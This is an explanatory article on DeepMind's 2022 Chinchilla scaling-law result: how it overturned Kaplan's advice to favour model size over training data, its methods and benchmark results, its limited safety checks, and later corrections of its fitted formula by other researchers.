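# DeepMind's Chinchilla result and what it meant for AI safety

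## Why did AI labs build ever larger models before 2022?

Chinchilla is a large language model that DeepMind, the London AI laboratory of Google's parent company, announced in March 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) used it to argue, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, that the biggest language models had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on, and that a smaller model trained on more text would do better with the same amount of computation. The result mattered both to companies that train such models and to people who worry about the risks of advanced AI, many of whom had been treating the size of the largest model as a gauge of how fast the field was moving. Given the evidence available in 2020, both groups had fairly good reasons to think that size was what mattered.

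### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A model's size, N, is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. In training, a computer runs the model over text and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, counting a passage again each time it is repeated.

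The loss is the average error in those predictions, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, averaged over a lot of text. Lower is better, and a loss of zero would mean the model gave every correct token a probability of 100%. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) reports that a Microsoft and NVIDIA model's loss on text kept out of training was 3.15 after the first billion tokens and 1.85 after 270 billion. This means the probability it gave to a typical correct token rose from about 4% to about 16%. No model reaches zero, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The irreducible loss is the part that would remain no matter how many parameters or how much text were used.

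Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training run takes. For models of this kind there is a handy approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six comes from counting. To make a prediction, the computer does one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, so two operations. Working out which way to shift the parameters takes about twice as many, so four more. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, did the sum for GPT-3, the OpenAI model of May 2020 with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens: 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion = 3.14 × 10²³ operations. That is 3,640 petaflop/s-days, one of which is a day's work for a machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second. (The sum leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, which usually accounts for less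 than a tenth of the total.)

A lab usually knows its compute budget, C, in advance, because it knows how many chips it has and for how long. With C fixed, doubling the number of parameters, N, halves the number of training tokens, D, so the lab has to choose how to balance model size against training data.

### What Kaplan and colleagues found

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained a wide range of Transformers, the neural network design that GPT-3 also uses. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the table that turns tokens into numbers. The training text ranged from 22 million tokens to 23 billion and came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

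The loss followed power laws, which means that multiplying an input such as parameters or compute by a given factor always cut the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the parameters cut it by about 5%, as long as the model had enough text. Ten times the compute, used efficiently, cut it by about 11%. Kaplan and colleagues found that the shape of the network hardly mattered, even when they changed the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40. A formula fitted to such experiments and used to predict the loss is called a scaling law.

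Size came out ahead of data because of how the loss behaved during a run. Kaplan and colleagues modelled it as the sum of two terms, one depending on the parameters and one on S, the number of times training had updated them:

L = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

where N_c and S_c are fitted constants. The second term dies away fast. Ten times the updates cut it to about a sixth, while ten times the parameters take only 16% off the first. Further training of a given model therefore soon stops paying, and a lab with budget to spare does better to start a larger model and stop it early, at a loss about 10% above where it would eventually settle. Kaplan and colleagues guessed that researchers typically went on to within 2%. To reach the same loss by their own recipe took a model 2.7 times as large, but 7.7 times fewer updates and 65% less compute.

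By this calculation, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27, where C is the compute budget. With ten times the budget, a lab should train a model 10^0.73 ≈ 5.4 times as large on 10^0.27 ≈ 1.9 times as many tokens. With a thousand times the budget, the factors are about 155 and 6.5. Kaplan and colleagues rounded the tenfold factors to 5 and 2, while Hoffmann and colleagues quote them as 5.5 and 1.8. Kaplan and colleagues also summarized the result as "Big models may be more important than big data."

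There were reasons for caution, and most of them are in the paper. Kaplan and colleagues had no theory of why the curves took the form they did, and said that without one it was hard to know when to trust them. Their largest model was less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. (Hoffmann and colleagues later traced part of the error in the exponents to a training schedule that Kaplan's team kept at one length for every run.)

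Kaplan and colleagues also worked out where their formulas had to fail. If data grew only as C^0.27, where C is training compute, there would eventually be too little of it to reach the loss that the compute trend predicted. The formulas began to conflict at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. Kaplan and colleagues described that point as many orders of magnitude away, which was true of their own experiments, but GPT-3 came four months later and used more than a third of that compute.

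### What the labs then built

Brown and colleagues openly followed the recipe with GPT-3, training "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, while Facebook's RoBERTa-Large, a more typical earlier model, was trained on over 5,000 (2 trillion tokens for 355 million parameters).

The loss continued to follow Kaplan's trend up to GPT-3, with only small deviations over another two orders of magnitude of compute. GPT-3 could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, and larger models did this better. The essayist Gwern recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that the GPT-3 paper met with "much scoffing" at the waste of training a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on benchmarks. Gwern wrote that, half a year later, researchers were saying they had predicted the results all along.

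Other labs then imitated GPT-3. *Jurassic-1* (Lieber, Sharir and colleagues, 2021) describes a very similar model from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, which reused GPT-3's batch size, learning rate and token count. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepMind's Gopher, which was larger than both. Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron-Turing NLG was larger still.

| Model | Developer | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Tokens per parameter | 6 × N × D (FLOP) |
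|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |

(Hoffmann and colleagues put Gopher's compute a little higher, at 5.76 × 10²³.)

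The number of training tokens hardly varies across the models in the table, but not because labs lacked text. Rae and colleagues collected about 2.35 trillion tokens for Gopher and used 12.8% of them. The counts aren't strictly comparable, since Jurassic-1 has a much larger vocabulary that includes whole phrases, so the same number of tokens holds about 39% more text than it would for GPT-3. Still, none of the teams behind these models was trying to find out how well a model would perform if trained on a trillion tokens.

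Megatron-Turing favored parameters over tokens more than Kaplan's exponents alone would justify. Under those exponents, a compute budget 2.7 times GPT-3's should go toward a model with about 2.1 times the parameters, trained on 1.3 times the tokens. Megatron-Turing had three times the parameters and slightly fewer tokens. However, Kaplan's fitted constants point to a model well above 175 billion parameters for GPT-3's own budget, so perhaps Microsoft and NVIDIA were catching up with the recommendation rather than overshooting it. Estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, Megatron-Turing's training compute was about 9,900 petaflop/s-days. That is almost exactly where Kaplan and colleagues had expected their own formulas to break down, though their estimate of that point was very uncertain.

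Smith and colleagues compared Megatron-Turing with GPT-3 on tasks given without any examples. Megatron-Turing scored 0.4 percentage points higher on LAMBADA, where the model must guess the last word of a passage, 1.3 points higher on HellaSwag, where it picks the most likely continuation, and nearly 18 points higher on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a paragraph. The gains from tripling the model's size were uneven, but the larger model did better on all three tasks, and a lab looking at these results in January 2022 had no obvious reason to stop building larger models.

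Labs also had commercial reasons to build larger models. In February 2022, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, including Kaplan, McCandlish and Brown, argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that scaling laws "de-risk investments" in large models. A company can work out in advance what it will cost to reach a given loss. Where a valuable output improves smoothly as loss falls, the company can also estimate the return, which is unusual for research. Prestige was another incentive, because a record-sized model advertises the institution that built it and helps it recruit. Ganguli and colleagues reported a burst of GPT-3-scale announcements starting about a year after GPT-3, from companies in China, Israel, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

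### Why people concerned with AI risk were watching

The predictable relationship between compute and loss that reassured investors was just as useful to people trying to anticipate AI risks. With a known formula and a reasonable guess at future compute budgets, they could predict something about future models before anyone built them, which had been hard to do in AI. Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who both worked on AI risk, appear in the acknowledgements of Kaplan's paper. Later in 2020, Cotra circulated the "biological anchors" forecast, which uses projections of training compute to estimate when transformative AI will arrive.

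In everyday discussion, people mostly quoted the parameter count rather than the formula. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) introduced GPT-3 by its 175 billion parameters, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion, and attributed "surprising behavior" to the increase in scale. At the workshop behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), several participants expected the trend to hold for models much larger than GPT-3. When Jurassic-1 appeared, *New GPT-3 competitor*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people write about AI risk, found it interesting that the model was barely bigger than GPT-3, because earlier trends had pointed to a successor with at least ten times the parameters.

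Parameter count was a fairly good shorthand while every lab trained on about 300 billion tokens. Compute rose in step with parameters, so ranking models by size gave nearly the same order as ranking them by compute. The shorthand failed for "mixture of experts" models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. Some of those had far more parameters than GPT-3 but were weaker, as the same LessWrong post pointed out. Comparing models trained on the same number of tokens also could not show the effect of training on a different number.

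How much people feared the next larger model depended on their temperament as much as on the evidence. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nost (2021) complained that everyone else seemed either too impressed and scared by scaling or not impressed and scared enough.

Ganguli and colleagues explained that scaling curves could predict a model's loss but not what the model could do at that loss. On three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of sums right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the full model got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%, DeepMind's models below 6 billion parameters stayed under 30%, and Gopher reached 60%. They compared the difference to that between weather and climate. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so performance on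 it can jump while the average changes smoothly.

Some of the abruptness may come from gaps in model size. The GPT-3 family has nothing between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and the Gopher family has nothing between 7 and 280 billion, so a steady climb across either gap would look like a leap on a chart. This is only partly reassuring for safety, because even if the ability improved gradually, someone looking at the loss curve and the small models would not have known to expect 80%.

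Ganguli and colleagues also tested a harmful use of language models, which they said nobody should adopt. They gave Anthropic's models short descriptions of defendants in Florida and asked which would reoffend. Accuracy rose with size to 63% at 52 billion parameters, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a risk-scoring program that American courts have used. When the description mentioned race, the largest model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.2 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, a worse ratio than COMPAS's. In a separate test, the toxicity of the models' writing also rose smoothly with size. If harmful abilities can appear in a large model with little trace in smaller ones, testing the smaller ones is a poor way to find them, and a jump in parameter count is a reasonable cause for concern.

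All this assumed that labs knew how to scale. Ganguli and colleagues compared model size, data and training time to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, in which too little of one limits what the others can do. They wrote that scaling laws could accurately predict the correct proportions. Labs were still relying on Kaplan's proportions.

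## What did DeepMind find, and how?

Hoffmann and colleagues went back to the choice that every lab faced before a large training run, which was how to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and training tokens. They wrote it as a minimization problem. Let L(N, D) be the loss that a model with N parameters reaches after training on D tokens. For a budget C, the task is to find

N_opt(C), D_opt(C) = the N and D that make L(N, D) smallest, provided that FLOPs(N, D) = C

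The budget determines D once a lab has picked N, so the lab only has to choose N. If N is very large, the budget runs out after relatively little text, while a model with a very small N trains on much more text but has too few parameters to make good use of it. The loss is lowest somewhere in between, and to plan, a lab needs to know how that point moves as budgets grow.

Like Kaplan's team, Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that the optimal model size and amount of training data follow power laws in compute, with N_opt growing as C^a and D_opt as C^b. The exponents must add up to about 1 because N × D is roughly proportional to C. The two teams therefore disagree about a single number, a, which Kaplan's team put at 0.73.

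No theory gives L(N, D), the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, so DeepMind's researchers measured it. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most of the models had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million. The training text came from MassiveText, which DeepMind had built for Gopher.

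### Matching the schedule to the run

Much of the result came from a change in how the learning rate was scheduled. The learning rate affects how far each training update shifts the parameters, and labs lower it as the run goes on. Hoffmann and colleagues lowered it tenfold along a cosine curve. They had to choose the curve's length in advance, and they found that a curve more than 25% longer than the run made the final loss clearly worse.

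Suppose a lab sets the learning-rate schedule for 130 billion tokens, then uses the loss at 20 billion to estimate how well a shorter run would have done. The learning rate is still high at that point, so the loss is worse than it would be if the schedule had ended at 20 billion. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for every model, which made short runs look less effective than they are.

Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than training data. At small budgets, where short runs are the natural choice, the handicap pushes the apparent optimum toward smaller models and longer runs. At larger budgets, runs come closer to the full schedule and the handicap fades. A line drawn through both ends therefore makes the best model size appear to grow faster with budget than it really does.

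### Three ways of finding the best size

Hoffmann and colleagues trained models ranging from 70 million to over 10 billion parameters. They trained each size four times, with learning-rate schedules whose lengths varied by a factor of 16. They plotted each run's loss against compute and, at 1,500 compute budgets, noted which run had the lowest loss. These points trace the lower edge, or envelope, of the curves. Power laws fitted to the model sizes and token counts at these points gave exponents of a = 0.50 for model size and b = 0.50 for tokens. All the points fell within the last 15% of their runs, when the learning rate had nearly finished falling, which supports the argument that the schedule should match the length of the run.

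DeepMind also ran a small direct test. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the optimal model size is 4.68 billion parameters according to Kaplan's formula and 2.86 billion according to the envelope method. DeepMind trained models of 4.74 and 2.80 billion parameters, each with that budget, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss.

**IsoFLOP curves.** "IsoFLOP" means equal compute. Hoffmann and colleagues fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each, using as many tokens as the budget allowed. For each budget, final loss plotted against model size forms a valley. Models to the left of the lowest point are too small, and models to the right were trained on too little text. The researchers fitted a parabola to each valley to find the model size at its lowest point, then fitted a power law through the nine lowest points. This gave a = 0.49 and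 b = 0.51.

This is probably the most convincing of the methods because it requires almost no assumptions. At each budget, one can see which model size had the lowest loss. Every point also comes from a finished run with a matching schedule. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the analysis on two other datasets and got a = 0.50 for C4, which is web text, and a = 0.53 for code from GitHub, so the result doesn't seem to be specific to MassiveText.

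**A fitted formula.** Finally, they pooled the final losses from both sets of experiments and fitted one equation to all of them:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

With the published constants, this is

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term, 1.69, is the irreducible loss, which should correspond to the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term is the penalty for a finite number of parameters, because even a perfectly trained model of size N falls short of an ideal predictor. The third is the penalty for limited training, because a real run makes a finite number of updates on a finite sample of text. The second term shrinks toward zero as N grows, and the third does so independently as D grows.

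To find the best split, substitute D = C / (6N) and look for the point where moving a little compute from parameters to tokens no longer helps. That happens when

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

Solving for N gives a power law in C with the exponent a = β / (α + β). The published constants give 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.45, and Hoffmann and colleagues report 0.46. The exponent is below one half because the token penalty shrinks more slowly than the parameter penalty, so the optimal number of tokens grows faster with compute than the optimal number of parameters.

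| Method | a (parameters) | b (tokens) | Best model for Gopher's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope of training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion parameters, 1.5 trillion tokens |
| IsoFLOP curves | 0.49 | 0.51 | 63 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion parameters, about 2.4 trillion tokens |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | – |

(The 2.4 trillion is Gopher's compute divided by 6 × 40 billion.)

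With an exponent of 0.50, the best use of ten times the compute is to train a model with 3.2 times the parameters on 3.2 times the tokens. Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 gives 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the tokens. The three methods share much of the same data, so they don't independently confirm the result, but they make different assumptions and all give exponents well below 0.73.

### What the formula gives for Gopher and Chinchilla

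Putting Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens into the published formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Over four-fifths of Gopher's avoidable loss came from the shortage of training tokens. Cutting the model to a quarter of its size adds 0.031 to the loss, while training it on 4.7 times as much text subtracts 0.088. Together, these changes raise the probability given to a typical correct token from about 13.6% to 14.4%. That is a small gain for a single prediction, but a fair share of the improvement still possible, since the formula puts the ceiling at about 18%, however much anyone spends.

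The published constants are too heavily rounded to show whether Chinchilla would beat a model with infinitely many parameters trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens. They give the infinite model a loss of 1.69 + 0.251 = 1.941 and Chinchilla a loss of 1.937, but this difference is smaller than the rounding error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found more precise values in comments in the Chinchilla paper's source files, and with those values the infinite model has a slightly lower loss than Chinchilla. Chinchilla has a lower loss than the real Gopher with either set of values.

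### The rule of 20 tokens per parameter

If the best N and the best D both grow as the square root of compute, then the ratio between them never changes, and one number is enough to describe the whole recipe. Hoffmann and colleagues tabulated what the envelope method recommends for models of various sizes:

| Parameters | Compute-optimal tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute, relative to Gopher |
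|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.2 billion | 20 | 1/4,761 |
| 10 billion | 205.1 billion | 21 | 1/46 |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 22 | 1 |
| 175 billion | 3.7 trillion | 21 | 6.7 |
| 280 billion | 5.9 trillion | 21 | 17.2 |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 21 | 221.3 |

The IsoFLOP method gives similar figures, from 20 tokens per parameter for a model with 1 billion parameters to about 26 for one with a trillion. These results led to the rule of thumb that a compute-optimal model needs about 20 training tokens for each parameter.

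The rule makes the sums easy. Setting D = 20N in C = 6 × N × D gives C = 120 × N², so

N_opt ≈ √(C / 120) and D_opt ≈ 20 × N_opt

For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the compute-optimal model has about 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, almost exactly the same as Chinchilla. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, but its budget would have suited about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters, while the compute-optimal size for its budget was about 85 billion. A 280-billion-parameter model like Gopher would have needed 17 times Gopher's compute and nearly 6 trillion tokens to be compute-optimal. *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a summary on DeepMind's website, described the existing models as "far too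 large for their compute budget".

The fitted formula doesn't lead to this rule. It favors smaller models trained for longer, and its recommended ratio rises with scale, from 27 tokens per parameter for a 1-billion-parameter model to 61 at 67 billion and 94 at a trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues put the difference down to the way the fit discounted the smallest experiments. (Besiroglu's team later found that the fitting program had stopped too early, and that a corrected fit also gives about 20.)

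*Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still presents the finding as approximately 20 tokens per parameter. It also stresses that this ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget, a condition people often forget. The ratio doesn't account for the cost of using the model afterwards.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

The three methods gave estimates of between 40 and 70 billion parameters for the best model at Gopher's compute. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the top of the range, citing the dataset and computational efficiency. A 40-billion-parameter model would have needed about 2.4 trillion tokens, slightly more than the whole of MassiveText. The formula predicts a loss of 1.931 for that model, only 0.006 below Chinchilla's. Loss changes little near the optimal size, so missing that size by a factor of two raises the loss much less than missing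 it by a factor of seven.

Chinchilla has 80 layers, the same number as Gopher, but each layer is half as wide. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, and a dash marks a missing score.

| Test | Chinchilla (70 billion) | Gopher (280 billion) | Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 67.6 | 60.0 | – |
| BIG-bench, average of 62 varied tasks | 65.1 | 54.4 | – |
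| RACE-m, a reading comprehension test | 86.8 | 75.1 | – |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 77.4 | 74.5 | 76.6 |
| Natural Questions, factual recall (64 examples given) | 35.5 | 28.2 | – |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite false answers (no examples given) | 43.6 | 29.5 | – |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a paragraph | 83.7 | 79.3 | 78.2 |
| Winogrande, working out what a pronoun refers to | 74.9 | 70.1 | 73.0 |
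| HellaSwag, likeliest continuation | 80.8 | 79.2 | 80.2 |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 81.8 | 81.8 | 82.0 |

Chinchilla's MMLU score, 67.5% according to the abstract, drew the most notice. GPT-3 had scored 43.9%. Seventy-three competitive forecasters had predicted, on average, that the best score in June 2023 would be 63.4%, and Chinchilla passed that 15 months early. Human experts were still well ahead, at an estimated 89.8%.

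Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher was broad but uneven. It was large on tasks that required recalling facts or understanding a long passage, and close to zero on HellaSwag and PIQA. On MMLU, Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 subjects, tied in two and did worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. On BIG-bench, it did worse on four of the 62 tasks, including two that test mathematical induction and logical arguments. Several of these losses involve formal reasoning, but Chinchilla also gained in high-school mathematics and abstract algebra, so the losses are only weak evidence that more text of the same kind helped less with formal reasoning.

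The paper also gives scores for 19 parts of the Pile, a large collection of texts, and Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on all of them. Jurassic-1 beat Chinchilla on two, a set of mathematics problems and a set of chat logs. Hoffmann and colleagues advise some caution about the comparison with Gopher, because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, so the test passages are more likely to have been in its training data. They put more weight on tests such as MMLU and BIG-bench, where they considered this less of a concern.

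PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google released within weeks of Chinchilla, outperformed it on a range of tasks. Google trained PaLM on 768 billion tokens, far fewer than the 20-to-1 rule recommends, but used about five times Chinchilla's compute. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that their scaling law predicts this result, because enough extra compute makes up for a poor split between parameters and tokens. They estimated that the same compute would have been better used to train a 140-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens.

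### How much the test could show

DeepMind's largest IsoFLOP experiments used 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and Gopher's budget was 192 times that. At the lower budget, the 20-to-1 rule gives an optimal size of about 5 billion parameters. Extrapolating from there to Gopher's budget with an exponent of 0.50 gives 69 billion parameters, while Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 gives about 230 billion, which is not far from Gopher's size. Over that range, a seemingly modest difference in exponents produces a large difference in model size, so training a model at full scale was a real test of which exponent was right.

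Chinchilla passed that test, but it was only one run. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two comparable models at large scale and no tests at intermediate scales. The comparison shows that 70 billion parameters beat 280 billion at this budget, but not which size is best. A model of 50 or 100 billion parameters might have done as well or better.

The power law also seemed to curve slightly. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the lower, middle and upper thirds of their training curves separately, the predictions differed, with the best model size growing more slowly at higher compute. If that bend continues, even their recommended models are too large for very big compute budgets. They left this for future work.

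DeepMind changed more than model size and token count between Gopher and Chinchilla. It also switched to a newer version of the optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters), kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training, altered how text is cut into tokens and adjusted the mix of sources. The new optimizer and the more precise copy clearly improved results when Hoffmann and colleagues tested them on a 680-million-parameter model. Some of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher therefore came from better engineering, and comparing the two large models can't show how much. The IsoFLOP curves don't have this problem, because they compare models of different sizes within a single set of experiments, and they also support the new proportions.

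### What the paper said about safety

Hoffmann and colleagues expected Chinchilla to carry much the same risks as Gopher, since the two models have similar designs and learned from the same data. They ran two checks and stressed that these were not comprehensive. The first used Winogender, a set of sentences in which a model must work out whether a pronoun refers to, say, a librarian or a child. Chinchilla was right 78.3% of the time and Gopher 71.4%. Accuracy rose by 3.2 points for male pronouns, 8.3 for female and 9.2 for neutral ones. The biggest gain, from 66.7% to 76.7%, was on sentences where the right answer for a female pronoun goes against a stereotype. The second check measured the toxicity of 25,000 passages generated without a prompt, as scored by an automatic classifier. The mean score was 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher, a difference the researchers called negligible.

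DeepMind concluded that Chinchilla seemed "less affected" than Gopher by bias and toxicity, a more favorable conclusion than the numbers support. Chinchilla's toxicity scores were, if anything, slightly higher. Those scores also came from unprompted passages, which are a mild test. According to the paper's summary of the model's behavior, toxic output was a particular problem when the prompt was toxic. Chinchilla resolved every kind of pronoun more accurately than Gopher, but the gap in accuracy between female and male pronouns widened from 3.3 points to 8.4.

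In a brief discussion of larger datasets, Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that training on trillions of tokens raises ethical and privacy concerns, because text scraped from the web contains abuse, prejudice and personal information, and a bigger scrape contains more of each even if the proportion stays the same. They called for closer inspection of datasets and expected larger ones to help only if the data was high-quality.

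The paper does not discuss catastrophic risk, or what might follow from telling every other lab how to get a better model from the same computers. It appeared at the NeurIPS conference later in 2022, where the organizers' checklist asked about negative effects on society. In response, Hoffmann and colleagues pointed to the bias and toxicity tests and to a standard information sheet about the model. DeepMind kept Chinchilla, the code and most of the data private, but Hoffmann and colleagues promised in the checklist to give "clear instructions on how to reproduce the results". The paper's conclusion also recommends the method as easy to reproduce in new settings.

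## Has the finding held up?

Hoffmann and colleagues made three claims, and each could be wrong without the others being wrong: that the best numbers of parameters and training tokens grow at the same rate, that the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, and that the loss follows their formula with the constants they published. Equal growth is compatible with 5 or 100 tokens per parameter, and the constants could be wrong even if the first two claims were right. Other researchers have since examined all three claims in detail, and the constants have held up least well.

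### The published formula

Besiroglu and colleagues, of the research group Epoch AI, wanted to refit the formula but did not have DeepMind's data, so they worked from a scatter plot of the training runs. DeepMind had published the plot as vector graphics, a format that stores the coordinates and color of every point. A point's position gave the model's size and training compute, and its color gave the loss to within about 0.01. The team recovered 245 runs this way. They set aside five in which the models were trained on less than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because the losses in those runs were far out of line with the rest.

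The published constants fitted the recovered points badly, and their error margins were suspiciously narrow. DeepMind had put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu's team got an interval about 50 times as wide (0.05) from 240 runs. Error margins shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so DeepMind would have needed 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000, but it had probably done fewer than 500.

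The paper had two mistakes. First, it printed the exponent for tokens as 0.28, while its source files had 0.2849. This rounding inflates the token penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The second mistake was in the fitting program, which searches for the constants that make the formula's errors smallest and stops when further steps hardly help. DeepMind's program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made the improvements look so small that the search stopped early, as one of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed. The early stopping also explains the narrow margins of error. DeepMind had estimated them by repeating the fit on resampled data, and the answers barely varied because the search barely moved from its starting point each time.

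When Besiroglu's team let the search finish, they got

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

In the refitted formula, the two exponents are almost equal, so the best model size grows as C^0.51, where C is training compute. This method now agrees with DeepMind's other two. For Gopher's compute, the refitted formula gives an optimum of about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to what DeepMind used for Chinchilla, whereas the published constants gave 40 billion parameters.

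The correction also changes how much better than Gopher the formula expects Chinchilla to be:

| Constants | Irreducible loss | Gopher's loss | Chinchilla's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, as printed | 1.690 | 1.993 | 1.937 | 0.057 |
| Published, before rounding | 1.693 | 1.967 | 1.921 | 0.046 |
| Refitted | 1.817 | 2.000 | 1.974 | 0.026 |

The predicted gain is less than half of what the printed constants imply. The shortage of training tokens now accounts for 72% of Gopher's avoidable loss instead of 83%, so calculations that used the printed constants overstated the benefit of more text. Such calculations appear in a popular blog post about running out of training data and, as Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledged, in some of Epoch's own work.

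The refitted constants are not very precise either. The standard error on 2085.43 is 1,293, and restoring the five discarded runs raises that constant to 12,530, though the exponent beside it also rises, which cancels much of the effect. The formula also extrapolates a long way to reach Gopher's budget, so 0.026 is a rough figure. Chinchilla's lead over Gopher on exams and reading tests doesn't depend on these estimates, because DeepMind measured it directly.

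### Why Kaplan's team got a different answer

If equal growth is right, somebody should be able to find out what went wrong in 2020. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, did this by first reproducing Kaplan's result and then removing the suspected errors one at a time. They used over 900 training runs, with 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters. At each stage, they also extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute to see what size of model the trend would recommend. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text:

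| Stage (each keeps the earlier corrections unless noted) | Exponent for model size | Best size at Chinchilla's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce Kaplan's setup | 0.835 | 3 trillion |
| Count the last layer | 0.706 | 787 billion |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 292 billion |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 183 billion |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.497 | 77 billion |

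(Kaplan's own exponent was 0.88 before his team adjusted it to 0.73 to allow for an inefficient batch size, the number of tokens that a model processes per update. The reproduction starts from the unadjusted version.)

The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team left this layer out when counting parameters and compute, which understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models in the reproduction and 90% for the smallest. The missing share shrinks as models grow, so the counted size rises faster than the true size and the exponent comes out too high.

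Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan's team used the same warmup for every model, about 1.57 billion tokens. For small models, this was at least as long as the entire best run. They had to keep training just to finish the warmup, so small compute budgets seemed to require a lot of text. Once budgets were large enough to avoid this problem, the best number of tokens rose only slowly, and most of the extra compute seemed to belong in a bigger model. Porian's team fixed this by setting each model's warmup, in tokens, equal to its number of parameters.

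Batch size caused a similar problem. Kaplan's batches held about 524,000 tokens, so the smallest models got only a few hundred updates in a compute-optimal run. Porian's team chose the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimizer setting separately for each model size. After all these corrections, the exponent was within 1% of one half, and the recommended model size was within 15% of Chinchilla's.

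All these errors affect small models most and fade in large ones, which made them hard to notice. Ignoring them had serious consequences because each one changed the slope of the trend fitted to the small experiments, and labs then extended that trend to models more than a hundred times larger.

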